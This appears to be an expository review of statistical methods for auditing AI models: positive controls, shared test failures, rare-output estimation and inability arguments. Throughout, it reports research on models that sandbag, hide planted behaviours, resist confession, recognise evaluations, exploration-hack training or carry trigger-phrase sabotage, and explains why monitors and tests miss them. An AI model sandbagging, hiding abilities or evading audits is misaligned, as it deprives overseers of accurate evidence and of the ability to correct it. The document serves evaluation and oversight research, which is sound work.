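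The reviewer makes mistakes too. If the reviewer confirms 90% of the true flags and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones, about 4 true flags and 5 false ones remain. The whole procedure's sensitivity drops to 36%, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 now takes about 8,320 clean outputs.

Checking flagged outputs also can't find the 6 cases that the test missed. The reviewer would have to read about 3,900 of the unflagged outputs, which would take nearly 2,000 hours, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Measuring how often the test misses takes much less time if the auditor runs it on material already known to contain the target.

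### Positive controls

A positive control is a model or dataset known to contain the target. Without one, nobody can measure a test's sensitivity or calculate how much weight a null result deserves. The likelihood ratio for one null result is (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*), where *s* is the sensitivity and *f* is the false-alarm rate. If false alarms are negligible, a null result cuts the odds that the target is present by 90% when sensitivity is 90%, but by only 10% when sensitivity is 10%. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as controls, but that almost none report how often their tests detect the target in them.

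The auditor needs a fair number of controls to estimate a test's sensitivity. If the test finds the target in 4 of 10 controls, the estimated sensitivity is 40%, but the 95% lower limit is only 15%. At that limit, the auditor needs nearly 20,000 clean outputs to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the test finds the target in 40 of 100 controls, the lower limit is about 32% and the auditor needs about 9,400 clean outputs.

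The controls also have to be as hard to detect as the real target. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An automated investigator then examined each model and submitted ten guesses about what was wrong with it. It succeeded in 51.3% of runs, averaged across its tools, on the easiest models to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and gone through stronger training against confession.

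If false alarms are negligible, an auditor who uses the easy models as controls will believe that finding nothing halves the odds of a hidden behaviour, but if the real target resembles the hard models, it cuts those odds by less than a quarter. The reduction may be even smaller, because false alarms may not be negligible. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

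Controls can be too easy for reasons unrelated to the target. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that a model trained to hold a false belief will often reveal it when asked whether it has any "surprising beliefs". The question works because of quirks in the artificial training documents, and a real flaw would not come from such documents.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give 61 models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that different versions showed the same quirk about equally often. Tools that inspect a model's internal calculations still found the quirk much more easily in some versions than in others. Mixing the quirk into the model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise, often made it harder to find than adding it afterwards,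 the usual research practice. The models have only about a billion parameters, so the gap may be larger or smaller in frontier models.

A badly made control can also make a test look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 models from that collection and found that one of the tools worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Crude training had damaged the others and apparently made their quirks harder to read.

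Some control models rarely show the behaviour planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models before using them, and only 7 passed. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. An auditor should run this kind of check first, since missing a behaviour that hardly ever appears shouldn't count against a test.

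### Tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones

A useful test catches unsafe models and rarely flags acceptable ones. Kaur illustrates this with invented success rates for red-team campaigns, in which an expert tries to draw harmful output from a model. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, and the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence, if unsafe models fail on 1 prompt in 1,000 and acceptable ones on half as many.

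Now suppose a different campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones. A failure is only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. Five independent campaigns that all fail cut the odds that the model is unsafe 7.6-fold, which is less than a single failure of the more discriminating campaign does. If both rates were 90%, a failure would provide no evidence. Readers need both rates to interpret a failure, so it is not enough for developers to report only an attack success rate.

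These numbers apply to whole campaigns. Each campaign counts as one trial because an early wrong guess about the model's weaknesses can spoil every later message. The 90% already includes the benefit of sending many messages, so an auditor who counted a 100-message campaign as 100 trials would count that benefit again and claim that the odds had fallen by a factor of 9¹⁰⁰.

Measuring how often a test raises false alarms requires models known to be clean. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which performed below their real ability unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The other three were honest. The team gave two of these odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning, and added layers that did nothing to the third, a small model, so that it looked larger. A second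 team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify the sandbaggers without retraining any model. It caught one but wrongly accused all three honest models. It missed the other sandbagger, Cedar, and reported that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed".

Taylor and colleagues rightly say that their ten models, including five from an easier practice round, are too few to estimate detection rates. In the harder round, the team accused one of the two sandbaggers and all of the honest models. Taken literally, those results would make an accusation evidence of innocence, but the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 1% to 99%. Similar methods had mostly worked in the practice round, in 40 person-hours, which is a warning that success on easy controls may not carry over to harder cases.

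The team then spent a further 80 person-hours on the audit, during which it could also train the models. It identified the sandbagging model it had missed and correctly concluded that one other model was not sandbagging. However, it lost confidence in its earlier, correct judgment that a third model was sandbagging, and it ended with two correct verdicts out of five.

### When every test can fail together

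Repeating a test helps only to the extent that its misses are independent, because a single cause could make every repetition miss. For example, the model might detect that it is being tested and underperform each time, or the auditor's software might garble every prompt.

Let *c* be the probability that a model with the capability defeats every test for some such reason. Otherwise, each test misses independently with probability 1 − *s*. If the capability is present, the probability of *n* null results is

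*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)ⁿ

If the capability is absent and the tests raise no false alarms, the probability of *n* null results is 1, so the expression above is also the likelihood ratio. As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the ratio approaches *c*. At *c* = 2%, the ratio cannot fall below 0.02, so null results can lower the odds that the capability is present by at most a factor of 50. The table uses a sensitivity of 40% per test.

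| Null results | Factor by which the odds fall if misses are independent | Factor with a 2% chance of shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 13 | 10 |
| 10 | 165 | 39 |
| 20 | about 27,000 | 49.9 |
| 50 | over 100 billion | 50.0 |

An auditor who starts from even odds can therefore never get the probability of presence below about 2%. Most of the reduction comes from the first ten tests.

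When tests can raise false alarms, extra null results can even weaken the evidence. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) showed this for police identity parades in *Too good to be true*. They supposed that 1% of parades are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Past a certain point, each further witness who agrees lowers it, because unanimity among so many witnesses suggests a biased parade.

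In an audit, too, a longer run of clean tests can be weaker evidence of absence. Suppose a harmless model sets off a false alarm in 1% of tests, but a model that defeats every test never does. The odds that the capability is present then fall at most 42-fold, after about 15 clean tests. After 100, they are only 18-fold lower than at the start, and after about 390 they are back where they started. If a test that normally raises false alarms has raised none in a long run, the auditor should check that it was working.

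The limit is absolute only if the shared failure is complete. If a sandbagging model slipped up in 1 test in 1,000, enough testing would expose it, but it would take 693 further clean tests to halve the odds that the model is sandbagging. Kaur argues more generally that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, that strategy limits what all the behavioural evidence together can reveal. Kaur presents this as a reason to expect a limit, not as a proof.

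Estimating *c* is difficult. To show at 95% confidence that it is below 2%, an auditor would need to test 149 independent controls, all capable and as evasive as the target might be, and catch every one. Catching all 56 AuditBench models would only show that *c* is below 5.2%, and that assumes the models are independent, although they have only 14 behaviours between them and all derive from one original model.

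Adding a method that fails for different reasons may be more productive. If a second method also has a 2% chance of complete failure, and the two failures are unrelated, the limit rises from 50 to 2,500. If the second method fails in half the cases where the first does, the limit rises only to 100.

### The highest danger detected

Auditors often test for several levels of danger and report the highest one they find. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled how far this report falls short of the truth. They put danger on a single scale, here from 0 to 10. Tests for levels above the model's true level *y* always fail. Tests at or below it succeed at a rate *r*, which can vary along the scale. The reported level is at most *x* if every test between *x* and *y* misses, which has probability

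exp(−∫ₓʸ *r*(*u*) d*u*)

If the rate is a constant *k*, the average shortfall approaches 1/*k* as models become more dangerous, so the estimate is biased downwards. (The paper calls the bias positive, but its formula subtracts the true level from the estimate, which makes the bias negative.) At a rate of 0.5, which reproduces the paper's figures for its weaker set of tests, a model with a true level of 7 is estimated at about 5 on average.

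In the paper's example, the danger threshold is 5. With a rate of 0.5 across the whole scale, the chance of never detecting that models have crossed the threshold is just under 10%. If evaluators build few tests for levels above 6, and the rate there drops to 0.1, the chance rises to 40%. An auditor therefore needs sensitive tests well above the threshold as well as around it. But if all the effort went there, the auditor would get little warning as models approached the threshold.

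Several of the model's assumptions matter for a negative claim, including the assumption that tests never raise false alarms. The highest reading is especially vulnerable to false alarms because one is enough to set the result. If an auditor runs 20 tests above an AI model's true level, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, the report has an 18% chance of being too high.

The model also treats misses at different levels as independent. At a rate of 2, which matches the paper's stronger set of tests, the chance of never detecting the crossing would be about 0.005%. If there is a 2% chance that a common cause makes the tests miss at every level, that figure rises to just over 2%, and better tests of the same kind would hardly reduce it. The single scale is another simplification, because an AI model can be dangerous at hacking and useless at biology, or dangerous only when it combines several moderate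 skills.

Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They found it hard to infer the detection rates their model requires from published evaluations by two testing organisations, Apollo Research and METR, so the model's percentages are only illustrations. The downward bias is a safer conclusion when false alarms are rare, since missed capabilities can only lower the highest level found.

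The highest level detected also gives only a lower bound on a model's danger, while a developer who claims that the model is below a threshold needs an upper bound. The paper leaves upper bounds to future work. An auditor can get closer to one by testing positive controls, which are models known to be just above the threshold. If the tests reliably find the capability in those models, a null result on the developer's model is much stronger evidence for the claim.

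## Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

An auditor using plain testing needs about three million attempts without misbehaviour to show that a model misbehaves less than once in a million attempts. Physicists and engineers have long avoided such large samples by making the rare event more common in a controlled way, then correcting the count for that change.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, first released in 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton posed this problem for language models and called it low-probability estimation. They estimated how often a model would rank a chosen token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely next one, given random inputs from a fixed distribution. The models had only one, two or four layers, so Wu and Hilton could also run about 4.3 billion inputs and compare their estimates with the measured rates.

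In that setting only the input varies, because the model always outputs its top-ranked token. Deployed models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful questions, without trying to bypass refusals, and used an automated judge to assess the answers. The table gives the share of questions that got at least one harmful answer.

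| Model | One answer per question | 10,000 answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these figures may be too high. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions even if every answer were harmless. The false-alarm rate on Olmo's answers must be lower than that, since the judge flagged nothing for 82% of the questions.

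### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the rate from far fewer answers:

1. The auditor alters a copy of the model so that it shows the behaviour much more often. Statisticians call this copy the proposal.
2. The auditor samples *n* answers from the proposal, and a judge marks the ones that show the behaviour.
3. For each marked answer *x*, the auditor computes its probability under the original model, *p*(*x*), and under the proposal, *q*(*x*). The ratio *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) is the answer's weight.
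4. The auditor adds up the weights of the marked answers and divides by *n*.

Suppose Model M gives a harmful answer to a certain question once in 10,000 attempts. A fifth of those answers are blunt instructions, and the rest give the same instructions but present them as educational. To keep the arithmetic simple, all answers of the same kind have identical wording.

| Answer | Probability under Model M | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
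|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.5 | not needed |
| Blunt instructions | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| "Educational" instructions | 0.00008 | 0.3 | 0.000267 |

The auditor can expect about 20 blunt answers and 30 educational ones among 100 drawn from the proposal. The estimate is (20 × 0.0001 + 30 × 0.000267)/100, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. If the auditor instead drew 100 answers from Model M itself, there would be a 99% chance that none were harmful.

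Real answers are long, which makes the weights hard to control. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences between the two models compound. If each token is 5% more probable under the original model than under the proposal, a 200-token answer has a weight above 17,000.

Angell and colleagues built their proposals by activation steering, which changes a model's intermediate calculations while it generates text. For the harmful questions, they compared those calculations on harmful and harmless requests, isolated a pattern associated with refusing, and partly removed it. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they blended the two models' next-token probabilities and switched to the original after a set number of tokens, beyond which the weight no longer changes. They chose the settings with an automated search on 10% of the questions.

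With 1,000 answers per question, the estimates mostly agreed with the rates that Angell and colleagues counted in 10,000 answers from the original model. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples can be enough to estimate a rate around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in tests on two of the models, with 20 leading questions for each trait.

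This comparison leaves out every question with no harmful answer among its 10,000, so it provides little evidence about rates far below 1 in 10,000. The published examples include an estimate of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, which is too low to check by counting harmful answers. One estimate for Qwen2.5-7B is exactly zero, which can't be right because a model that samples freely gives every possible text some probability.

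*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reach rare outputs without steering. The method starts from a finished text, cuts it at some point and has the model rewrite the rest. It accepts or rejects each rewrite by a rule that favours extreme values of a chosen measure, and corrects for that preference afterwards. The paper tests the method on a model with 8 million parameters, trained on children's stories, to estimate how often the model writes something very hard to read.

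### When the proposal misses part of the behaviour

Suppose the altered copy of Model M gives blunt instructions half the time but the educational kind only once in 1,000 answers. A blunt answer now has a weight of 0.00004 and an educational one a weight of 0.08. In 90% of audits with 100 samples, the auditor sees no educational answers and about 50 blunt ones, and estimates a rate of 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate. In most of the remaining audits, the auditor sees one educational answer, and the estimate is about eight times the true rate. The average over many audits is correct, but a single audit will usually give an estimate that is too low.

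The auditor cannot tell from the result that the estimate is too low. All the marked answers have the same weight, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000 and excludes the true rate of 10 in 100,000. If the proposal never gave the educational answer, more sampling would not correct the estimate.

High estimates are more trustworthy than low ones. An importance-sampling estimate is never negative and is correct on average, or too low on average if the proposal can't produce some of the behaviour. By Markov's inequality, it is at least 20 times the true rate in at most 5% of audits. If the judge raises no false alarms and the auditor fixes the proposal in advance, dividing the estimate by 20 gives a 95% lower bound on the true rate. A developer who claims that a behaviour is rare needs an upper bound, and no such rule gives one. Importance sampling can refute the developer's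 claim, but it can confirm the claim only if the auditor has separate grounds for thinking that the proposal covers every form of the behaviour.

Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, tested how well proposals do this. They generated 50 million short replies to each of 20 real user prompts with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model, and searched the billion replies for seven simple features, such as profanity or a Chinese character. This gave them true rates and thousands of genuine examples. They chose 21 combinations of prompt and feature, with rates from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000, and used several methods to build proposals for each.

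The number of samples a proposal needs depends on how closely its examples of the behaviour resemble the original model's. Let *D* be the average, over genuine examples, of the logarithm of how much more probable each one is under the original than under the proposal, counting only outputs that show the behaviour. (This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) An accurate estimate then takes roughly

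e^*D* / (share of the proposal's outputs that show the behaviour)

samples, and with fewer the estimate is likely to be too low. In one task, the original model swore in about 1 of 18,000 replies to a question about the phrase "get sandbagged". A system prompt chosen to make it swear gave a *D* of at least 25, which calls for about 80 billion samples. Simply counting swear words in the original model's replies would be far cheaper.

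With 960 samples each, the estimates based on the best system prompts were typically wrong by a factor of 20 to 90. The most accurate proposals came from fine-tuning the model on genuine examples, but their estimates were still wrong by a factor of about four, or a little over three when Xun and colleagues blended them with the original model. They also required about 4 million model runs per task, mostly to collect the genuine examples. This fine-tuning doesn't help an auditor who only wants the rate, because the median task yielded 1,221 genuine examples, and simply counting those would give the rate to within about 3%.

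These results are much worse than those of Angell and colleagues, perhaps partly because of the kind of behaviour studied. A model that refuses harmful questions can often answer them once the refusal is removed, so one internal change can have a large effect. In PosteriorBench, steering always raised four of the features above the required 10% of outputs but never did so for the other three, which included mentions of goblins. An auditor should therefore first test a method on a similar behaviour that is common enough to count, as a positive control.

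### Approaching the event in stages

When a behaviour comes in degrees, an auditor can estimate a small probability as a product of larger ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to estimate the probability of extremely long replies, which waste computing time. The method needs only black-box access, so it works on closed models.

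They define the input distribution with a small open-weight model. A random draw of 200 numbers determines 40 points in that model's token embedding space, and the tokens nearest those points form the prompt. They send 1,000 such prompts to the model under test and keep the 100 with the longest replies. They then make small random changes to the numbers behind those 100 prompts, rejecting any change that shortens the reply below the current cut-off, until they have a new set of 1,000 prompts, and repeat the procedure.

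For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cut-offs rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. In the last set, 33.5% of replies reached the target of 20,000 tokens. Each earlier stage kept one prompt in ten, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 prompts, and plain sampling with the same number would have produced about one such reply.

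The smallest rate in the main results was 2.3 in 10,000, for Sonnet at medium effort and a target of 6,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts. Eshra and colleagues also tested ten open-weight models and checked four of their estimates against plain sampling. Averaged over five runs, all four estimates fell within the 95% intervals from that sampling. They make no claim about accuracy at rates below the range they checked.

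Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, went down to 1 in a billion by returning to Wu and Hilton's small models and measured rates. They compared three approaches:

- Importance sampling over input texts often failed to find any input that produced the chosen token, and then gave an estimate of zero.
- An older method of Wu and Hilton's records the model's internal activations on real inputs, splits each into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. It avoided zeros but overestimated, most of all for the rarest tokens.
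- Parulekar and Liu's own method moves through the space of activations in stages. Its estimates were closer to the true rates overall but more scattered.

For the two activation methods, the spread of errors between tokens ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, so an individual estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten or more. The measured rates are also uncertain, because those near 1 in a billion are based on only about four occurrences.

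Which method did better depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalised. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate. An auditor checking a claim that something is rare should usually prefer overestimates, though a method that tends to overestimate can still underestimate. Parulekar and Liu say their own estimates are not certified bounds, partly because their sampler can reach activations that no actual text would produce.

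### Projecting to deployment scale

A developer may test 1,000 queries and then serve a billion. Erik Jones and colleagues addressed this gap in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) using each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the behaviour on one attempt. They use the largest probabilities in a small test to predict the largest among many more queries.

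The prediction relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, which implies that the upper tails of many distributions take one of a few standard shapes. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. If the top of the plot is nearly straight, they extend the line to rarer queries.

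Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and 1 in 1,000 has one above 10⁻³. On the straight line, each tenfold drop in frequency halves the exponent. One query in 10,000 would have a probability above 10⁻¹·⁵, or 3%, one in 100,000 above 18%, and one in a million above 42%. The developer should therefore expect a deployment of a million queries to include one that produces the behaviour on about two attempts in five, although only one of the 1,000 test queries had a probability above 1 in 1,000.

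The projection is sensitive to the few points that determine the line. If the 1-in-1,000 value had been 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻³, the prediction for a million queries would fall from 42% to 6.5%.

Jones and colleagues report successful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. Because estimating elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling took a lot of compute, they often used the probability of one specific, hand-written reply instead. Angell and colleagues point out that importance sampling could estimate the elicitation probabilities themselves.

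Angell and colleagues also tried a simpler prediction. They estimated the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds a threshold elicitation probability as 1 − *F*ⁿ, where *F* is the share of test queries at or below that threshold. They had another model reword 309 of their harmful questions 25 times each, and used 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries to predict the worst cases among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set and the random split put rewordings of the same question in both. Without a fitted tail, the formula gives a probability of zero for any threshold that no test query exceeded, however large *n* is.

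### Assumptions behind the estimates

All of these methods need an event that someone can define and a judge can recognise. Importance sampling is especially vulnerable to false alarms on ordinary answers. In the Model M example, a refusal has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly marked one refusal among the 100 answers as the event, the estimate would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 50. An auditor should read the marked answers with the largest weights before reporting an estimate.

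The methods also need a known input distribution, and the results can depend heavily on the auditor's choice. When Eshra and colleagues changed the small model that generates the prompts, some estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude. The open-weight model Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 produced extremely long replies to 54.5% of prompts from one distribution and 0.9% of those from another. Eshra and colleagues describe their figures as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

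Even a light rewording can change a question's rate. The question with the estimate of exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. One of its 25 rewordings, which asked for ways to "degrade" someone, had an estimated rate of 14%. A low rate for one wording therefore can't support a claim about the topic.

The last assumption is that no separate mechanism stays inactive throughout the sample. A hidden behaviour with a trigger breaks it. Suppose that Model M writes sabotaged code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, and that 1 query in 10 million contains it. The overall rate of sabotage is

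P(trigger) × P(sabotage | trigger) + P(no trigger) × P(sabotage | no trigger)

Importance sampling on ordinary prompts estimates only the last factor. Even if it correctly estimates that factor at 1 in a trillion, the overall rate would still be about 1 in 10 million, which is 100,000 times as high.

Altering the model doesn't solve this. Steering might switch on the sabotage in the altered copy without the phrase, but the importance weights would then cancel it, because the original model gives sabotaged code almost no probability on those prompts. The estimate would be right for the test prompts but wouldn't apply to prompts containing the phrase. The auditor should still read the altered copy's raw answers, since unexplained sabotage in them would be a reason to investigate.

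Staged methods fail when a secret phrase triggers the behaviour, because they need partial progress to follow. A longer reply is a step towards an extremely long one, but a prompt with nine tenths of the secret phrase may get the same reply as a prompt with none of it. Without that signal, searching over inputs is no easier, because there are far too many possible phrases to try.

Tail extrapolation has no data on the trigger either. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the phrase, so the fitted line would almost certainly be the same if the trigger didn't exist. The likelihood ratio of a clean test is 0.9999, which is almost no evidence that the trigger is absent. In a deployment of a billion queries, about 100 would contain the phrase. This assumes that people type it only by chance, but someone who knew the phrase could put it in every query.

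## Showing that a model cannot do something

A run of failures puts an upper bound on how often a model succeeds under the conditions of the test. A developer who says that a model *cannot* help to build a weapon also needs to show that nobody will do better under other conditions. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out this reasoning step by step and called it an inability argument. It comes down to four premises:

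1. The test tasks stand in for the danger. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm and choose safer "proxy tasks" to represent them.
2. The evaluators' elicitation (the prompting, tools and training they used to bring out the model's best performance) was at least as good as a real user's.
3. The model did not underperform on the tests.
4. The model failed by a wide enough margin that later improvements in tools or training won't make it dangerous.

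An argument that a model is harmless does not establish its conclusion if any of its premises is false, though the model may still be harmless. If the argument has four premises, each with a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 20%.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) examines these assumptions more closely. Scheming means that a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, but much of the analysis applies to any dangerous capability. Evaluators identify the capabilities that each route to harm requires, write tasks to test each capability, and combine the results. They have to include every route, and there is no agreed procedure for making sure that they do.

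How to combine the results depends on who is using the model. Suppose an attack has three independent steps, which Model M completes with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 20%. Working alone, it completes the whole attack 4% of the time. With a user who can do the hardest step without help, the success rate rises to 20%. A test of the model working alone therefore can't support a claim about what a skilled person could do with it.

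### Can failures set an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart object to the elicitation premise by arguing that evaluations cannot set upper limits on a model's capabilities. They add that models can learn from material in their prompts. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might learn the missing skills that way, so those failures would not show that it cannot do the whole task.

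Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from early 2025, offers a partial answer. The developer can test the model with a "bounding adversary", a team at least as dangerous as the people it worries about, instead of having to find the best the model can do. If the concern is terrorists acting alone, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than all of them combined.

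The comparison holds only while conditions stay fixed, because no team can reproduce the work of all the researchers who will later improve tools and training methods. Redwood Research suggests repeating the tests as methods improve. That works if the weights stay on the developer's servers, because the developer can then still restrict or withdraw the model.

The other protection is a safety margin. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing easier versions of a dangerous task to see how far the model is from being able to do the real one. They give GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, as an example of a model with a large margin. But margins can disappear quickly. Naptime's scaffolding made GPT-4 Turbo about 14 times as successful at exploiting software flaws, so a margin that allowed for a tenfold gain would have been too small.

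These replies work when the claim covers only specified kinds of people and a limited period. They are much weaker against a state that steals the weights, and they don't cover a model that acts on its own. Clymer and colleagues expected inability arguments to stop working as models improve, since a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities. Developers would then have to rely on control arguments, which are arguments that safeguards would stop a capable model from causing harm.

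Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model and nobody can recall it, so OpenAI needed an especially strong adversary to bound the risk of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They used reinforcement learning with web browsing on biology tasks related to creating threats, and they trained the model on hacking competitions in a coding environment. The resulting models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased the biological capabilities available.

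This is much better evidence than a test of the released model, since few attackers could match OpenAI's training. But any error in OpenAI's rating of o3 would also affect this result. The result also doesn't cover training methods invented after August 2025, which attackers can apply to the same weights for as long as copies exist.

### When training removes underperformance

A skilled test team can still get a misleading result if the model performs below its ability. Redwood Research lists three possible reasons: the model may be sandbagging, it may still be averse to harmful tasks after training, or it may be imitating a human who would do the task less well.

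Training a helpful-only version of the model, which doesn't refuse, should also remove underperformance that is spread across many tasks, because some of it will show up and the training will correct it. But a model that holds back only on a few strategically important tasks could pass through that training unchanged. To deal with this, the developer has to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself or on very similar tasks. Redwood Research argues that this works if three conditions hold.

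First, training can correct underperformance only if it occurs on the training tasks, so a model that would underperform on the test tasks must also underperform on the training tasks. With few tasks, this condition can fail by chance. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly puts five in the training set and five in the test set. If the model holds back on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set. If it holds back on three, the chance that all three are in the test set is 1 in 12.

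Developers may also deliberately make the training and test sets different, so that training doesn't teach the skill they want to measure. The model could then underperform only on the test set. When a model trains on long answers written by humans, it may also distinguish them from its own. It could then imitate them during training and still underperform when it writes its own answers in the test.

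Second, the training signal must penalise underperformance. If human graders can't tell a mediocre answer from the best the model could give, training won't push the model towards its best. Training on demonstrations can even lower performance. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a model that solves physics problems best by running simulations. If every demonstration derives the answer with algebra, training will steer the model away from its stronger method.

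Third, training must remove what it penalises. Reinforcement learning can fail to do this because it only strengthens behaviour the model tries. A model could avoid its best strategies throughout training, which researchers call exploration hacking. Human overseers can counter this by telling the model which strategy to try. Clymer and colleagues therefore regard failure after training on good demonstrations as stronger evidence of inability than failure after reinforcement learning.

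Gradient hacking is a more speculative failure, in which the model interferes with the training process. Redwood Research worries more about ordinary problems, such as having too few demonstrations. It also sees reason for optimism, because "don't hold back" is a simple change to learn, much like "don't refuse", which takes very few examples.

Barnett and Thiergart point out that better training can't bring out every ability a model has. If a model could find a kind of software flaw that no human has discovered, nobody could write the demonstrations needed to draw out that ability.

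### Do models recognise evaluations?

In an early 2025 post, Redwood Research said it did not think the models of the time could sandbag in a targeted way. If that was right, testing a helpful-only version was enough. Redwood acknowledged that nobody had rigorously investigated the question. There was already some evidence against this view. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which models deliberately underperformed in controlled settings without being told to.

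Targeted sandbagging requires a model to recognise when it is being tested. GPT-5.2 nearly always recognised traditional evaluations when OpenAI showed them to it. In June 2026, Anthropic published measurements of test recognition in Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable model. The researchers translated the model's internal activity into text and checked whether the text mentioned testing. They also measured internal patterns associated with being tested, and asked the model afterwards how likely each conversation was to be artificial.

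Measured awareness was generally high, though the model often did not express it. Awareness was lowest in scenarios built from real coding sessions. The three measures correlated only weakly with one another, so at least some of them are noisy or measure different things.

When Anthropic suppressed one of the patterns, the model mentioned less often that it was being tested and misbehaved somewhat more. Suppressing some unrelated patterns for comparison changed misbehaviour by a similar amount, so the effect on misbehaviour is less certain. The experiments also didn't measure skill at dangerous tasks. They show that Mythos 5 can often recognise a test, but not that it underperforms when it does.

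Balesni and colleagues describe three ways to argue that a model isn't sandbagging. The developer can show that the model is unable to sandbag, monitor its reasoning for signs of sandbagging, or use training to prevent it. The first argument has become hard to defend for leading models. It is also circular when the developer is testing for a capability that sandbagging requires, such as strategic deception.

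Monitoring depends on the model writing down its intentions. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on an earlier Anthropic model, questions whether a model hiding its abilities would do so, and predicts that monitoring will fail when it matters most. It also reports Anthropic's answer that a sandbagging model might not always reveal itself but probably would at least once. That answer is reasonable for a model that needs written reasoning to plan, but it gives no protection against a model that can plan without it.

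### Recovering an ability without proving that it was hidden

To test whether training restores hidden ability, researchers need models whose true ability they know. They use password-locked models, which underperform without a password. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so these models are positive controls for elicitation.

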